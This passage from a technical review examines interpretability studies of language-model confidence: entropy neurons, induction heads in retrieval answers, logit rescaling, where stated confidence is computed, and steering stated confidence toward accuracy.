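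This neuron thus lowers confidence in a situation where the model tends to be overconfident. That reduces the average loss but doesn't require estimating whether the particular prediction is wrong.

### Induction heads when the model answers from documents

In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) looked for the same link in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Good answers often copy from these documents. Copying involves induction heads, so it could also activate the entropy neurons and make correct answers look uncertain.

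Kuleshova and colleagues first tested whether induction heads are more active when answers are faithful. A head that has nothing to copy tends to put most of its attention on one position, often a punctuation mark. They used this concentration as a sign of inactivity, and this measure separated unsupported answers from supported ones with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73 in four settings.

On correctly answered questions from CoQA, a set of conversations about a text, ablating the five strongest induction heads raised the entropy more than ablating five random heads, so copying makes the model more confident overall. The same ablation lowered the activation of the entropy neurons in all three models tested, although the size of the drop varied between answers. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer hardly changed it.

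These results extend the link between induction heads and entropy neurons from repeated strings to document-based answers. The entropy neurons offset only part of the confidence that copying adds, since the heads still lower the entropy overall. Kuleshova and colleagues chose entropy neurons only by how evenly they affect the logits, without requiring a large output vector, so some of these neurons may not work through the normalization.

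It is less certain that this offset explains why entropy is poor at detecting unsupported answers. To correct for the offset, Kuleshova and colleagues multiply the entropy by the measure of induction-head inactivity, which lowers the score of answers that rely on copying. For Llama 2 13B on MS MARCO questions, this raised the AUROC of maximum entropy from 0.62 to 0.73. But inactivity predicts unsupported answers by itself, so multiplying by it could help even if entropy neurons had no influence. On CoQA, where the ablations had shown the mechanism operating, the version that uses averages scored within 0.01 of plain average entropy for five of the six models. A more direct test would be to recompute the entropy with the entropy neurons ablated and check whether it detects more unsupported answers.

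### When late rescaling separates the probe from the output

Entropy neurons in the last layer can't affect a middle layer's hidden state, so they could make a probe on that state disagree with the MSP. Suppose two questions each have two options. The leading option's logit is ahead by 2 on the first question. It would be ahead by 3 on the second, but the entropy neurons halve the logits there, which reduces the lead to 1.5. The MSP is then higher on the first question, while the probe could still assign higher confidence to the second.

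| | Lead before rescaling | MSP before rescaling | Lead after rescaling | MSP after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 2 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Second question | 3 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

A probe that has learned to estimate the lead before rescaling gives the second question the higher score, while the MSP is higher for the first. Neither Platt scaling nor a single fitted temperature can remove this disagreement. The better order depends on why the network rescales the logits. If it shrinks them when it is likely to be wrong, the output contains a useful correction that the probe lacks. But if it shrinks them because the answer repeats part of the prompt, the correction may be unrelated to errors.

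A predictor with access to all the logits could still undo the shrinkage. The normalized state always has the length $\sqrt{d}$. Apart from the few directions that the unembedding matrix ignores, the logits determine that state, including the length of its visible part, $\hat r$. The factor by which the ignored directions have shrunk the logits is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat r\rVert}{\sqrt d} = \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2+\lVert n\rVert^2}}$$

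In the nitrogen example, this factor is 12/15 before the entropy neuron acts and 12/20 afterwards. Dividing the earlier logits (4, 2, 2 and 1) by 0.8 gives 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 1.25, and dividing the later ones (3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.75) by 0.6 gives the same values. These are the logits the model would produce if the ignored directions were empty, and their MSP is 0.84. A linear decoder can't compute this factor because it depends on the length of a vector, and a predictor that receives only the four option logits can't compute it either. So if a middle-layer probe seems to outperform an output baseline, the cause could be late rescaling that a better baseline would correct.

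A researcher could settle this with little compute by measuring the MSP as usual, measuring it again with the entropy neurons fixed at their average activations, and comparing both with the same middle-layer probe. If the second MSP agrees much better with the probe, late rescaling explains part of the disagreement. If it also ranks the answers better, the rescaling was hiding useful information. Repeating the comparison with the normalization's divisor held constant would cover every component that changes the length of the final state.

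Neither neuron study makes this comparison. Stolfo and colleagues measured next-token prediction and left question answering to future research. Kuleshova and colleagues used questions, but their comparison doesn't include a correctness probe on a middle layer. Rescaling in late layers could also contribute to the poorer calibration of probes near the output. But late layers don't always make confidence worse, since the output ranked answers better than the probes did for the larger models that Roy and colleagues tested.

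### Do answer logits behave like graded evidence?

The difference between two answers' logits predicts correctness, but it could be a rough measure of preference with no clear relation to the strength of the evidence. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested this with a model of decision-making from neuroscience. The observer receives evidence of strength $\Delta$ for one of two options, plus some internal noise $\varepsilon$:

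$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon$$

The sign of $d$ determines the choice, and its distance from zero determines the chance that the choice is correct. The experimenters show pictures to models that accept images and ask for simple judgements, such as which of two patches has the higher contrast. This lets them set $\Delta$ exactly. A model without random sampling gives the same logits for the same picture every time, so the experimenters vary irrelevant details, such as the position of the shapes, in place of noise.

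If the logit difference behaves like $d$, it should pass four tests:

1. The model chooses an option more often as the evidence for it gets stronger.
2. The logit difference rises steadily with the evidence.
3. Among pictures of equal difficulty, a larger difference means a higher chance of being correct.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the difference grows on correct answers and shrinks on wrong ones.

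The least obvious prediction is that stronger evidence brings $d$ closer to zero, on average, when the choice is wrong. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and $\Delta$ is 0, the average distance of $d$ from zero is 0.80 for both correct and wrong choices. At $\Delta = 2$, it is 2.06 for correct choices and 0.37 for wrong ones. A mistake then requires enough noise to outweigh strong evidence, and the noise rarely exceeds that amount by much, so $d$ usually ends up near zero.

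Qwen2.5 7B passed all four tests. On the contrast task, evidence strength alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, the logit difference with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. For each unit of added evidence, the logit difference rose by 8.08 on correct answers and fell by 1.11 on wrong ones. The paper reports the same pattern for the other three models it tested. On more complex visual reasoning, the logit difference still predicted correctness beyond the difficulty of the question, but the full pattern did not hold.

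This is good evidence that output probabilities can track the strength of the evidence in simple two-option tasks, but it doesn't establish that they contain all the relevant information in the network. Suppose irrelevant details of a picture add a second disturbance, $\eta$, to the logits. The model then chooses by the sign of $\Delta + \varepsilon + \eta$, which still passes all four tests because $\eta$ acts as more noise. If another part of the network represents $\eta$ separately, a probe could subtract it and predict correctness better than the logits do. The size task contains a simple disturbance of this kind, since Qwen chose "below" only about 12.5% of the time when the evidence favoured neither answer.

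### Where the model computes its stated confidence

A model might work out its stated confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or it might assess the answer while reading or writing it, store the result, and retrieve it later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, mostly with trivia questions.

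Gemma first answered each question. A new prompt then contained the question, the answer, a line break, instructions to rate the answer in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally "Confidence:". The two most important token positions are the line break after the answer and the colon at the end. Tokens can't attend to later text, so the hidden state at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow it.

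Kumaran and colleagues changed the hidden state at one position and layer in four ways. *Steering* adds a fixed vector, here the average state for very confident ratings minus the average for very unconfident ones. *Patching* first damages the answer's tokens throughout the prompt and then restores the original state at one position. *Noising* replaces one state with an average over many questions. *Swapping* inserts the state from a different question.

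| Intervention | At the line break | At the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Confidence moves up or down, most at layers 21–25 | Same, most at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Restores about a quarter of the lost confidence at layer 25 | Restores nearly all of it in late layers |
| Noising | Disrupts some ratings, most at layer 25 | Disrupts some ratings after layer 30 |
| Swapping | Confidence moves toward that of the other question, most at layer 26 | Same, at later layers |

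These interventions had no comparable effect at the token immediately after the line break, although a linear probe could decode confidence and correctness from that token too. Decoding alone would have suggested that both positions matter, but the interventions showed that the line break is the one that affects the rating.

The line break has its effect in earlier layers than the colon, which fits the storage account. The swaps are the strongest evidence that the stored information concerns confidence. Swapping in a state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swapping in a state from another high-confidence question did not. The swapped state also contains everything else that goes with low confidence, such as the obscurity of the topic, so it isn't a pure measure of doubt.

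To trace how information moves between tokens, Kumaran and colleagues blocked some tokens from attending to others, using a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control did. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, mainly in layers 22 to 28. This suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

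The results were less clear with the longer prompt. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break had no effect, presumably because the hundred or so tokens in between could pass the information on. When no later token could attend to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. When only the line break could attend to it, 40% changed. The line break therefore stores much of the information, but some also reaches the rating by other routes. Because the tokens in between come after the request has begun, some of the assessment could still happen there on demand.

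The claim that the assessment is automatic also needs qualifying. The prompt opens with a statement that the model will see a question and its own earlier answer. This statement comes before the line break and could itself trigger an evaluation, even though it doesn't mention confidence.

Other models gave broadly similar results, except for Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Patching and swapping at the line break changed its stated confidence, but noising there had no more effect than the control. The model can apparently do without the copy at the line break because its reasoning text also contains information about confidence, especially near the end.

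### Is stated confidence more than log-probability?

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the stored information is just a copy of the answer's token probabilities. They summarized the log-probabilities of the answer tokens in six numbers, including the mean, the minimum and the values for the first and last token. A regression on all six explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained another 38%.

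The hidden state's contribution may be larger, because a regression with a better-tuned penalty on large weights explained about 75% of the variance from the line break's state alone. By either estimate, stated confidence depends on much more than these six numbers. The interventions also support this. Steering, patching and noising the last token before the answer had no effect on the rating, even though that token's hidden state produces the probabilities for the first answer token.

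However, predicting the model's stated confidence is different from predicting whether its answer is right. Gemma's stated confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's mean log-probability, which needed no fitting. Some of the extra information in the stated confidence could reflect a habit, such as rating familiar topics highly, rather than correctness.

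The hidden state at the line break may still contain evidence about correctness that the output lacks. Testing this would require comparing predictors 7 and 5 on the ladder, with correctness as the target and a baseline that includes more of the output than these six numbers.

### Steering stated confidence toward accuracy

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models have a good internal estimate of their accuracy but fail to state it. They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict the share of answers that were correct. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.80 with that share. A second probe predicted the confidence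 that the model stated when asked only for a rating.

The weight vectors of the probes for accuracy and stated confidence were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents the two separately. Dissimilar weights are weak evidence for this, as in the comparison of probes across tasks. The case is stronger with a further analysis, which used ten directions for each quantity and found the two sets about as far apart as random ones. But subtracting the average state for low values from the average for high values gave directions with a cosine of up to 0.26. The separation is therefore incomplete, and its size depends on how researchers define a direction.

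That cosine changed sign when the prompt asked for a solution as well as a rating, and reached −0.63 at one layer. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and suggest that working on a hard problem inflates confidence. But their prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they use hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The change must therefore come from the wording of the prompt or from preparation for the task.

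To build a vector that steers stated confidence, researchers asked each question with 11 notes that encouraged confidence ratings from very low to very high. The vector is the average difference between the hidden states that led to high and low ratings of the same question. Adding it to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B raised average confidence on mathematics from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. A vector built from mathematics questions also worked on trivia, and vectors from base models worked on their instruction-tuned versions.

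Comparing ratings of the same question removes differences in topic and difficulty, but not the differences between the notes that produced the high and low ratings. The vector may therefore represent an instruction to sound confident, rather than the state that makes a model confident when nobody has told it how to answer. The vector's size is also a concern, because at the strongest setting in these tests it is 75% as long as a typical hidden state, compared with 6% or 15% in the work by Kumaran and colleagues. Even their 15% vector moved the states slightly outside the range of natural variation they measured, although an equally large change at the control position had no effect.

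Miao and Ungar then used steering to improve calibration. They estimated the model's accuracy on a question with a probe, recalibrated that estimate with isotonic regression, and chose the steering strength so that the model's stated confidence should match the recalibrated estimate. The table gives the ECE on mathematics problems.

| Model | Stated confidence | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
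| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The ECE fell by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, a wider range than the 4 to 7 that the paper claims. After steering, the model in effect outputs the score of a probe fitted to correctness labels. The comparison doesn't include the probe's score by itself or a recalibrated version of the stated confidence, so it can't show that steering improves on either.

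Nor does successful steering prove that the model normally uses the direction. Suppose the stated confidence depends on the sum of two numbers in the hidden state, $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{stated confidence} = \sigma(u + v)$$

If $v$ is zero on every real question, all natural differences in confidence come from $u$, but adding 1 to $v$ would still raise the stated confidence exactly as much as adding 1 to $u$. The last layer is an extreme case, because adding the unembedding row for "9" and subtracting the row for "1" there will make almost any model state a higher rating, whatever it uses to assess its answers.

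A stricter test removes variation along the direction instead of adding to it. The researcher sets every hidden state's component along the steering vector to the average and checks whether the stated confidence still varies between questions. If it varies as much as before, the model normally gets its confidence from somewhere else. If the variation largely disappears while the answers stay the same, the direction is part of how the model normally produces its stated confidence. That result would still apply only to the rating the model writes. To test whether the same signal also influences the answer, the researcher would have to change the signal before the model answers and measure how often the model switches to another option or declines to respond.
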